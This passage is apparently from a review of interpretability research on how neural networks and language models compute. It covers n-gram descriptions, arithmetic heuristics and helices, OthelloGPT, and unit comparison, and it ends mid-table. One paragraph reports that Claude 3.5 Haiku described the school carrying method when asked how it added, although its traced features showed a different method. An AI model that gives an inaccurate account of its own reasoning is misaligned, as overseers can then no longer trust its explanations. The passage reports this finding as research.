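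They wanted to know how much of the network's success the linear classifier could account for. Let Y be the correct answer, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the amount by which knowing F reduces the uncertainty about Y. Their measure is

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

where the last term is the information that F gives about Y to someone who already knows L. When the network had just become as successful as the linear classifier, μ was 80 per cent of I(F;Y). With a random classifier of equal success in place of the linear one, the figure was 31 per cent. (By the same formula, two classifiers that are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors would give 34 per cent.) So the network and the linear classifier were largely getting the same photographs right. As training continued, the network became more accurate and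 μ stayed roughly level, which suggests that the network kept what it shared with the linear classifier and added to it.

This measure is more lenient than an agreement rate. A network that copied the linear classifier and then flipped a fifth of its answers at random would score 100 per cent, despite agreeing with the classifier only 80 per cent of the time. For this task, Nakkiran and colleagues also chose the linear classifier that best fitted the network. They warn that the network's boundary between the two answers may be very complex.

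In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort cartoon bees into good and bad using three features (wing length, body pattern and number of legs), which gave eight possible bees. They trained a network with 20 hidden neurons on the same task. A one-feature rule was right for most of the bees, and both the people and the network learned the bees that fitted such rules sooner than the exceptions. The sensitivity of their answers also rose as they learned. Sensitivity is the number of features that would each change the answer if altered alone. It is 1 for every bee under a one-feature rule, and averages 1.5 under a majority vote over the three features.

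If a simple cue is enough for the whole task, a network may never learn to use more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this with artificial data in which the features differ in complexity. In one dataset, a single cut-off on the simplest feature separates the two classes. Along each of the other features, the classes alternate in bands, so a rule using that feature needs five pieces. After training, the researchers scrambled some of the features and measured the chance that a network ranked a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced this to 0.5, the same as guessing, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.0.

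A one-cue rule therefore describes these networks almost perfectly even after training. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such evidence came from partly artificial datasets, because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with a single hidden layer. In most photographs and text, no single cue determines the answer, so using other cues continues to reduce training error.

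*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes a theory of the order in which networks learn. It conjectures that the time needed to learn a function depends on its "leap", roughly the largest number of new features the network has to combine at once to make further progress. If one part of a function depends on a single feature and another part depends on that feature and a second one, the network can learn the first part and then the second. Parity has no such first step because no bit helps on its own. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks under technical assumptions, so for larger networks the conjecture is only a guide.

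### Averages before combinations

A dataset's regularities can also be sorted by how many parts of the input they involve. First-order statistics are averages, such as the average brightness of each pixel in pictures of ships. Second-order statistics describe pairs, such as whether two pixels tend to be bright together, and third-order statistics describe triples. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) introduced the idea, called "distributional simplicity bias", that networks use low-order statistics first. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) traces the same order in the training of a perceptron, a very simple classifier, which responds to means and variances before anything more complicated.

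Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, explain why this might happen by writing a network's average loss as a sum with one term for each statistic of the data:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)] = \sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial^{\alpha}\mathcal{L}(\mu)}{\alpha!}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^{\alpha}\big]$$

Here μ is the average input, and α lists which pixels a term involves and how often. The expectation on the right is a statistic of the data, and the derivative in front of it measures how strongly the network responds to that statistic. Dividing by α! shrinks the high-order terms, so averages and pairwise statistics should matter most at the start of training. Belrose and colleagues present this argument only as motivation, since it depends on the derivatives being well behaved in an untrained network.

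They then tested the idea in two ways. If a network relies on low-order statistics, changing them should change its answers, and removing all other information should not make it less accurate. For the first test, they edited photographs from one CIFAR-10 category until the pixel averages and pair statistics matched those of another, while altering each picture as little as possible. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40 per cent of these pictures to the new category. Random guessing would assign 10 per cent to it, and a network that still recognised the original category would assign fewer.

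The other test used random images that shared only the averages and pair statistics of a category. People cannot recognise these images as ships or birds, but networks early in training often classified them correctly. Later in training the networks' accuracy on them fell, in many cases below 10 per cent. It fell little for handwritten digits, whose averages and pair statistics are almost enough to draw a recognisable digit. How long these statistics predict a network's behaviour therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

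### A preference that exists before training

Networks favour simple functions even when their weights are random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions of seven yes-or-no features. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, a number with 39 digits. The researchers filled a ten-layer network with random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. They measured the complexity K of a function f by how well its list of 128 answers compresses, and found that its probability obeys a limit of roughly this form, with constants a and b:

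$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so almost all functions are complex. But the probability that a network with standard random weights computes any particular function falls as K rises, which approximately cancels this growth. Such a network is therefore about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

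Mingard and colleagues next trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. In a second version, they weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a much wider range, which puts this type of network into a "chaotic regime". Both versions fitted the training inputs perfectly, but when the true function was simple, the second made significantly more errors on the test inputs. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted the training inputs did no better than guessing.

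This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps networks generalise, but weaker evidence that a trained network has a short description. Both versions did badly when the true function was very complex. The preference also applies only to functions that fit the training data, so a network that fits complicated data can't be much simpler than the data allow. And a function with a short description can still depend on every feature, as the majority vote does.

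### Rules made by counting words

In text, low-order statistics are word counts. Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of single words, word pairs and longer runs play the same role in text as averages, pairwise statistics and higher-order statistics do in images. An n-gram rule predicts the next word from these counts.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, uses a flexible kind of n-gram rule. For each word of the preceding text, the rule may keep the word, drop it, or accept any word in its place. The rule then searches the training text for runs that match this pattern and counts what comes next:

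$$R(t) = \frac{\text{number of matching runs followed by } t}{\text{number of matching runs followed by anything}}$$

Suppose the text so far ends in "the tired dog" and the training text has these (invented) counts:

| Pattern | Matches | slept | barked | ran | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tired dog | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the [any word] dog | 200 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| dog | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 200 |

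The full pattern gives "slept" a probability of 6/8, or 75 per cent. Under the wildcard pattern the most likely word is "barked", at 45 per cent, and under the single word "dog" it is "ran", at 40 per cent. Nguyen measures the distance between a rule and a language model as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no word gets probability from both. If the model gives "slept" 70 per cent, "barked" 20 and the other two columns 5 each, its distance is 0.10 from the full pattern, 0.50 from the wildcard pattern and 0.60 from "dog", so the full pattern is the best rule for this prediction.

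Patterns that cover up to seven tokens yield 378 rules. Nguyen picked the best rule separately for each prediction of two models, one with 160 million weights trained on simple children's stories (the TinyStories dataset) and one with 1.4 billion trained on Wikipedia. He also tried smaller sets of rules, and a single fixed procedure that always uses the longest run of recent tokens found in the training text, up to seven. The table shows how often each approach's most likely token matched the model's on new text, when he selected rules to minimize the largest difference from the model in any one token's probability.

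| Rule used | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best of 8 rules that keep only the most recent tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best of 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match, so the figures of 79 and 68 per cent don't measure how well the rules forecast the model. In the dog example, one of the three patterns matches the model whether its top prediction is "slept", "barked" or "ran". Adding rules makes a match more likely even if they are unrelated to the model. If ten rules, unrelated to one another, each matched a fifth of the model's choices, 89 per cent of the choices would match at least one rule. The effect is smaller for Nguyen's rules because they overlap heavily, but he points out that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary would always reach 100 per cent. He calls his rules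 descriptive and not explanatory because they don't determine in advance which rule will apply. The fixed procedure does make forecasts, and it matches the model about half the time.

On TinyStories, the average distance from the model's full set of probabilities is 0.47 for the fixed procedure and 0.27 for the best of the 378 rules. The extra rules do capture something, since a trivial set with one rule per token would not generally achieve small distances. But the description must also include the choice of rule, which takes up to 8.6 bits per prediction. An alternative is to keep the fixed procedure, mark the predictions where it fails, and write out the model's token for those, from a vocabulary of about 32,700. This takes at most 7.5 bits per prediction on average and reproduces the model's most probable token every time. A better code would shorten both descriptions, and the chosen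 rule has the advantage of approximating the model's other probabilities too. Even so, the 79 per cent agreement may come mostly from choosing a rule for each prediction. The description must also include the table of counts, which for each length of run could have up to 480 million entries, one for each token of the training text, while the model has 160 million weights.

How much a model's predictions vary between training runs helps indicate when a rule will work. Nguyen trained the same model five times on the same stories in different orders. Where the five versions made similar predictions, an n-gram rule tended to match them closely, even if the preceding words were rare in the training text. No single rule could match all five versions where their predictions differed.

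He also tracked the fit during training. The model first moved towards rules of every length, then away from those using four tokens or fewer, but kept approaching those using six or seven. Belrose and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training. The models' loss on artificial text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs was lowest between about step 64 and step 256, then rose until about step 1,000 as the models moved away from these frequencies.

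In the larger Pythia models, the loss on artificial text fell again later in training, apparently for a different reason. By then the models could pick up patterns from the text they were given (in-context learning), and their loss decreased over the course of each passage. The second drop therefore doesn't show that the models had gone back to using pair frequencies on ordinary text.

A close match to word counts also doesn't show that a network stores a table of counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) cites earlier proofs that transformers can represent any n-gram model. But it reports that transformers trained on artificial languages with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities did worse than methods that simply count.

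### Three measurements and 1,418 saved models

A stricter test uses one formula for all of a model's predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict the probability that a language model gives to a word w from three measurements:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_1(w) + \beta_2 \log p_5(w) + \beta_3\, \text{sim}(w)$$

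Here p₁ is the word's overall frequency in a large body of text. The 5-gram probability p₅ is based on how often the word follows the previous four words, and uses shorter sequences when the full one is missing. The last measurement, sim, compares the word's vector with the average vector of the words before it. It captures associations like one from an earlier experiment, where putting "airplane" before "I want to become a" made the model BERT more likely to fill in "pilot".

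The researchers applied the formula to 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion weights and included Pythia, versions of GPT-2, and small models they trained themselves using two non-transformer designs. The test words came from natural sentences that did not appear in any of the training data. For each checkpoint, they fitted the four β values on about 78,000 words and checked them on another 39,000, where the formula fit almost as well. This avoids the main weakness of Nguyen's method, because the same β values apply to every word and nobody adjusts the formula after seeing a prediction.

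The β values followed the same course in every model. The weights on similarity and word frequency rose first, while the 5-gram weight stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it. The frequency weight then fell as the 5-gram weight rose sharply, and then the changes slowed. Larger models ended with less weight on frequency and more on 5-grams. In the small models that the researchers trained themselves, predictions correlated with each other at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, across different random starts and even across the three designs. These models' behaviour therefore depended little on the particular training run.

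The fit was best when the weight on word frequency peaked, with an R squared between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. R squared then dropped steeply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and fell most in the largest Pythia models. After the first few dozen steps (128 steps for the smallest model), it never fell below 0.5.

The "up to 98%" in the paper's abstract is the share of variance explained during a brief early stage of training, when a model has learned little more than which words are common. Any formula that includes word frequency will fit a model well at that stage. For the largest models late in training, the share is much closer to half.

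The difference between an R squared of 0.98 and one of 0.5 is larger than it may sound. Suppose a model's word probabilities typically differ from their average by a factor of ten (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The formula's typical error would be a factor of 1.4 with an R squared of 0.98, and a factor of 5 with 0.5. An error of a factor of 5 means that the formula could put a word at 10 per cent when the model gives it 2 per cent or 50 per cent, so it wouldn't help much in predicting what the model will write.

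An R squared of 0.5 is still substantial for three measurements, but any competent predictor of English would produce part of it, because common words are more likely than rare ones and words tend to follow their usual neighbours. Michaelov and colleagues find that the models give common words more probability than the 5-gram measurement alone would imply, which they call overweighting. This need not be a mistake, because counts of five-word runs are often small and unreliable, so a good predictor would rely partly on overall word frequency. Earlier studies that the paper cites give better evidence that models misuse these cues. In those studies, larger models continued to favour common phrases and related words even where these were wrong.

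Michaelov and colleagues observe that the largest models were already beating smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the stage when the formula's fit to them declined most, and suggest that these models were responding to more complex cues that the formula misses. This is plausible, since R squared weights every word equally. In a 100-word solution to an arithmetic problem, the formula could predict 99 ordinary words reasonably well and miss the number that makes the solution right or wrong. A description with a high average fit can therefore leave out the behaviour people most want explained.

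However, the evidence for this is a correlation, and two measures that both change as a model trains will often be related. The study didn't check whether the poorly predicted words were the ones that mattered for the benchmarks. Better simple measurements might also account for some of the missing half, since the formula uses runs of only five words and a crude measure of similarity that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

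### Longer contexts and hidden grammar

Counting longer runs of tokens can improve an n-gram description, but the table of counts soon becomes too large. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are about 2.5 × 10^27 possible contexts of seven tokens. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, replace the table with a "tree-gram", a model that predicts by merging neighbouring positions. A context window of eight positions becomes five, then three, then two. Each position holds a list of d numbers, so researchers can adjust the context length and the amount the model can store independently.

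On children's stories, tree-grams predicted the next token from about eight tokens of context nearly as well as the best available estimate of what is possible. They did much better than other n-gram methods. With longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested, deep transformers of the same size did better than tree-grams. Das and colleagues say this could be because they have not yet found the best way to train tree-grams. When the model could choose between different ways of grouping the positions, removing up to 95 per cent of the groupings had little effect.

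These results support the task claim more than the fidelity claim, because they don't measure how often a tree-gram and a particular transformer make the same prediction. A tree-gram is also too large to be a short rule. It contains large tables of learned weights and small neural networks, and in the main comparison it had as many weights as the transformer. But its structure is easier to control and analyse.

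*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies an artificial language in which the ideal prediction is known exactly. A sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three symbols at the next level. Each of those expands in the same way, and the symbols produced by the third expansion form the sentence. The transformer has to predict the last symbol. Each level has eight possible symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of 2 pairs or 16 triples, which makes 432 rules in all. The longest sentences have 27 symbols, and there are more than 10^16 sentences of that length.

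The same short run of symbols can arise in different ways, much as "I saw him with the binoculars" has two readings. The last three symbols of a sentence may come from one expansion into a triple, or the last two may be a pair that follows something unrelated. Parley calculated the loss that a predictor would have if it used only the two preceding symbols and could not tell these cases apart. It is

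$$\ln 2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

which is equivalent to choosing between about 3.4 equally likely symbols. A predictor that knew it was looking at a triple would have a loss of ln 2, equivalent to choosing between two.

The transformer's loss fell in stages that matched such calculations. It first levelled off near 1.21, where a rule about neighbouring symbols described the model's performance well. It then fell to the loss calculated for triples, later to that of a predictor that knows two levels of the grammar, and finally to that of one that knows all three. Parley compared copies of the model from about 1,000, 16,000, 262,000 and 2.1 million training steps. At each stage, a simple classifier could read from the model's activations the hidden symbol needed for the next improvement in prediction. The information was therefore present, and the timing suggests that the model used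 it, but Parley did not remove the information to see whether the predictions got worse.

In the early stages, a matching loss is only indirect evidence about the model's outputs, because different predictors can have the same loss. The evidence is stronger in the final stage, because a model can reach the lowest possible loss only by giving the same probabilities as the ideal calculation. A model close to that loss must therefore give nearly the same probabilities.

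The description that fits the network at the end of training need not be much longer than the one that fits at the beginning. A table of frequencies for every run of three symbols has 512 entries, and the grammar has 432 rules, though using the grammar also requires a procedure for parsing sentences. A table of contexts covering the whole sentence would need about 3 × 10^23 rows. The local rule stops fitting because the model starts to use distant symbols, but another compact description, the grammar, then fits. Parley could find this description because he had written the grammar himself. Nobody has a comparably complete grammar for English, or for everything else a language model learns from text.

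## Arithmetic and board games: many small rules added together

Arithmetic lets researchers compare a model trained on ordinary text with a fully known rule. The school method for subtraction fits on a page and works for numbers of any length. A language model that subtracts correctly might use a similar method, or it might have memorised the answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue for a third possibility, a "bag of heuristics", in which the model gets the answer by adding up the effects of thousands of partial rules.

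### How Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models with public weights, mainly Llama3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. It represents any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the prompt "226 - 68 =" has four tokens and the answer has one.

They used activation patching, a technique related to ablation, to find the parts of the model that matter. They ran the model on this prompt but replaced one component's activation with its value from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. The neuron layers do most of the remaining computation. A simple classifier could read the answer from the activations at the last position, but only from layer 16 of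 32 onwards.

The resulting circuit consists of all the neuron layers and a small number of attention heads, six for most operators and twenty for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues measured its faithfulness as

$$F(c) = \frac{N(c) - N(\varnothing)}{N(M) - N(\varnothing)}$$

where N is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. M is the whole model, c is the circuit with every other component fixed at its average activation, and ∅ is the model with all components fixed in this way. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average.

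A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gives the same answer as the model 96 per cent of the time. Suppose N is 0.40 with everything fixed and 0.976 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then 0.96, but the circuit's top choice is wrong, because N would be 1 if it were correct. The test also used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it doesn't show whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

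Nikankin and colleagues then found that keeping only 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5 per cent of the layer, was enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. Roughly 45 per cent of each operator's important neurons are unique to it.

For each neuron, they plotted its activity for every pair of numbers and listed the answers whose scores it raises. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Some neurons respond to remainders or to digits, such as a 5 in the tens place of the result. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it is even or below 100, and mostly pass information to later layers instead of raising an answer's score directly.

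A simplified version with four rules shows how partial rules can select one answer. Each rule adds one point to every candidate that fits it.

| Rule active for 226 − 68 | 158 | 157 | 168 | 148 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result has a 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
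| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. The model's neurons work on the same principle, though there are far more than four and they differ in strength.

### How well the labels fit the neurons

A program assigned the neurons to types of heuristic, and 91 per cent of the top neurons fitted at least one type. To test a label such as "result between 150 and 180", the program lists the prompts that fit the label, then lists an equal number of prompts to which the neuron contributes most. The neuron gets the label if the two lists overlap by at least 60 per cent. Because the lists are the same length, the overlap gives both the precision and the recall of the label.

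This threshold is harder to meet for some labels than for others. If both numbers in a subtraction range from 0 to 300, about 9 per cent of the non-negative results fall between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to this range would overlap with it by about 9 per cent. The first number is even in half of the prompts, so a neuron unrelated to that label would overlap with it by 50 per cent. The figure of 91 per cent is therefore stronger evidence for narrow labels than for broad ones. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that people chose the list of possible labels, which may not match the categories the model uses.

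The ablations are better evidence that the labels matter. Removing all the neurons with one label reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the label from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and reduced it less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several rules support each answer. In the table above, removing the rule about even numbers leaves 158 in the lead, while removing the range rule leaves it tied with 258. Another reason is that some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their label.

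In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons whose labels matched a given prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not match. The labels therefore help predict which neurons the model needs for a given question.

As a description, though, the bag of heuristics is long. A lookup table for adding two numbers from 0 to 300 would have 90,601 rows, or about 28 for each of the 3,200 labelled neurons. The list of neurons is shorter than the table but much longer than the instructions for adding in columns. A full description would also have to state how strongly each neuron promotes each answer.

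### Why the model makes mistakes, and how the rules develop

Llama3-8B answers 97 per cent of these additions correctly but only 84 per cent of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and concluded that the model fails mainly because its rules promote the correct answer too weakly. The questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the errors came from having too few rules. However, these neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

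This explains little. A model makes a mistake precisely when the correct answer doesn't have the highest score, so it isn't surprising that the correct answer had less support. The difference was also small. A good description of the model would predict which wrong answer it gives, such as 148 instead of 158, but the comparison did not test this.

To see how the rules develop, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest copy that did well at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, neurons that kept their labels until the end accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution on average. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas the small modular addition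 networks memorised answers before developing a general mechanism.

But even the finished Pythia-6.9B answers only 30 per cent of the additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions correctly, so its training shows how a weak ability develops. A model that reaches nearly perfect accuracy might develop differently.

### Addition as rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a much shorter description. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, a later version of Llama3-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, meaning that positions on them repeat after that many numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, a shape like a coiled spring.

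On this account, the models add by rotation, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. If every circle has equal weight, the candidate answers to 36 + 59 get these cosine scores.

| Period | 95 | 94 or 96 | 85 or 105 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4.00 | 1.12 | 3.81 | 4.00 |

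The small circles easily separate 95 from its neighbours, but only the largest circle separates it from 85 and 105. The circles can't separate 95 from 195, so the model needs the line, or something like it, to get the hundreds right.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activations for that number. Inserting the real activations for the correct number raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting the values predicted by the helix formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain why it works.

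They also traced the main steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. Neuron layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later neuron layers turn it into an answer. About 1 per cent of the neurons are enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts when the rest are held at their average activation. Replacing these neurons' inputs with a formula made of waves and lines preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

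The account has gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, the central step of the clock algorithm. The evidence for the helix of the sum is weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they suggest that a model may combine rotation with other methods. For some other tasks, such as integer division and solving x − a = 0 for x, the helix restored less of the answer than a general-purpose summary of the activations did.

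### Rough size and last digit

A third account describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced how the model's internal features influence one another and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", and gives a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Only 95 fits both results. More generally, if the estimate is off by less than 5, the number nearest to it with the right last digit is always the correct answer.

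When someone asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The traced features showed a different method. A model can therefore produce a correct answer but describe its own rules incorrectly.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in a wide range of texts other than sums, such as academic citations where the year depends on the journal's volume number. In one citation, replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

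### Whether these accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same computation at different levels. The rule "the result ends in 8" sounds like an alternative to a circle, but a neuron can implement it using one. Suppose the neuron's input is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-8)}{10}$$

This equals 1 if the sum ends in 8, 0.81 if it ends in 7 or 9, and less for every other digit. So a neuron that is active only when its input exceeds 0.9 responds only to sums ending in 8. The wave describes the neuron's input, and the heuristic describes when the neuron is active. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be a third description of the same information.

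Examples from Nikankin and colleagues fit this idea to different degrees. One addition neuron in Llama3-8B most strongly promotes 164, 163, 464, 363 and 63. These numbers are close to multiples of 100 apart, as expected from a wave with period 100. Another neuron promotes only the numbers from 250 to 259, so explaining it also requires something like the line. A third neuron, for subtraction, promotes 192, 384, 288 and other multiples of 16. None of the four periods in the helix would pick out these numbers, which supports their objection that waves explain only part of the mechanism.

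The accounts also differ about whether the rules share a source. If many neurons read a few circles, a formula and a set of thresholds can replace the long list of heuristics. This is not possible if each neuron learned its rule separately. Similarly, a model could find the last digit by rotation or, as the feature for 6 and 9 suggests, from a table of digit pairs. Both methods give the same digit, but damage to one table entry should affect only sums with those digits, while damage to a circle should affect many sums.

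More recent evidence supports the shared source, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 using the same base-10 addition that it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. They had expected that it might add on a circle of 12 months instead. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, take part in all the tasks they studied. These neurons form separate groups, each computing the sum for a circle with a different period.

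For 6 + 8, one group computes that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and another that it ends in 4. Nikankin and colleagues found rules of this kind, but here they are parts of one system that the model uses for several tasks. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports that changing the positions on the circles changes the month the model names. The researchers made the circles many times larger than normal to get this effect, so Goodfire calls the account incomplete.

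The 28 neurons compute sums in one layer, whereas the 3,200 in the earlier study cover half the model's layers and include neurons that turn a sum into a choice of token, so the 28 don't replace them. The newer result also doesn't cover multiplication or division, so the bag of heuristics may still describe those better.

A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee that the model answers reliably. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers all the month questions with sums of at most 12, but only 36.3 per cent of the full set, in which sums go up to 96. A sum of 12 or less is already the number of a month, so the model doesn't need to subtract 12. Since the model is 98 per cent accurate on ordinary sums of numbers below 100, the conversion back to a month probably causes many of the errors. The model may also add less precisely when answering month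 questions, since further training on the task sharpened its base-10 circles.

Researchers could choose between the descriptions by using each one to predict a single model's wrong answers. Rotation with the equal weights in the table above predicts that errors of 10 are more common than errors of 1. A bag of heuristics could predict that either kind is more common, depending on the strengths of its rules, so researchers would have to specify those strengths in advance.

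### A board built from local rules

The same disagreement arose over OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million weights that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT learned from lists of random legal moves, such as C3 and C4, with no picture of the board.

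Earlier work nevertheless claimed that the network computes the full state of the board. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the original researchers could read the board from the network's activations with a complex classifier but not with a simple one. A simple classifier works if it labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Editing the activations to represent a different board also changes which moves the network treats as legal.

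This suggested that the network might follow a compact procedure, first working out the board and then applying the rules of the game. In 2024, researchers examined both steps more closely and found many local rules instead. One rule is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because edge and corner squares are more likely to be legal late in the game.

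The second step also uses local rules. A neuron may detect one or more of the lines of discs that make a move to a particular square legal. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board. Neurons in three of the later layers detect 75 per cent of them with a score above 0.99 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and 91 per cent with a score above 0.9. In most of the layers with such neurons, removing a single neuron reduced the probability of the matching move by only 1.5 per cent on average. The researchers said they could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

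The local rules are compatible with the claim about the board, which concerns what information the network has. The rules describe how the network gets and uses that information, and many rules that each update a few squares can together produce a complete board.

The network's architecture also favors this approach. An ordinary program would replay the game, updating the board after each of up to 60 moves. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, and it can't feed a board computed in a late layer back into an early layer at the next move, so it has to process many moves and squares in parallel. Rules that are usually right, followed by corrections, may be close to the best solution available.

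One sentence describes all 1,036 patterns: start at any square, go in any direction, and look for one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of your own. Counting the possibilities for all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036. But the network has separate neurons for separate squares, rather than a single part that applies this rule everywhere, and some neurons detect their patterns better than others. The sentence describes the task well, but a full description of the network would have to include these differences. They may help explain why about one in 10,000 of the network's top predictions is an illegal move, which would never happen with a short program that applied the rule.

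Nikankin and colleagues point out that a bag of heuristics is less surprising in Othello than in arithmetic. A finite set of local rules can cover every position on Othello's fixed-size board, but no finite list of ranges can cover all numbers, because they have no upper limit.

### Comparing quantities with different units

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seven models with between 4 and 32 billion weights convert two quantities to a common scale or weigh separate cues from the numbers and units. It uses questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The first quantity has the larger number but the second has the larger unit, so the two cues point to different answers.

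For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂, and units of size s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

$$\text{margin} = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the brackets are about 1.96 and −2, so the margin is about −0.04, which means the second quantity is slightly larger. All the models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate when it was near zero.

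Sasaki and colleagues then fitted linear surrogates to predict how strongly each model prefers one answer to the other. The table shows the R squared on new questions about metric lengths for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The last column covers pairs where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Information used by the surrogate | All pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
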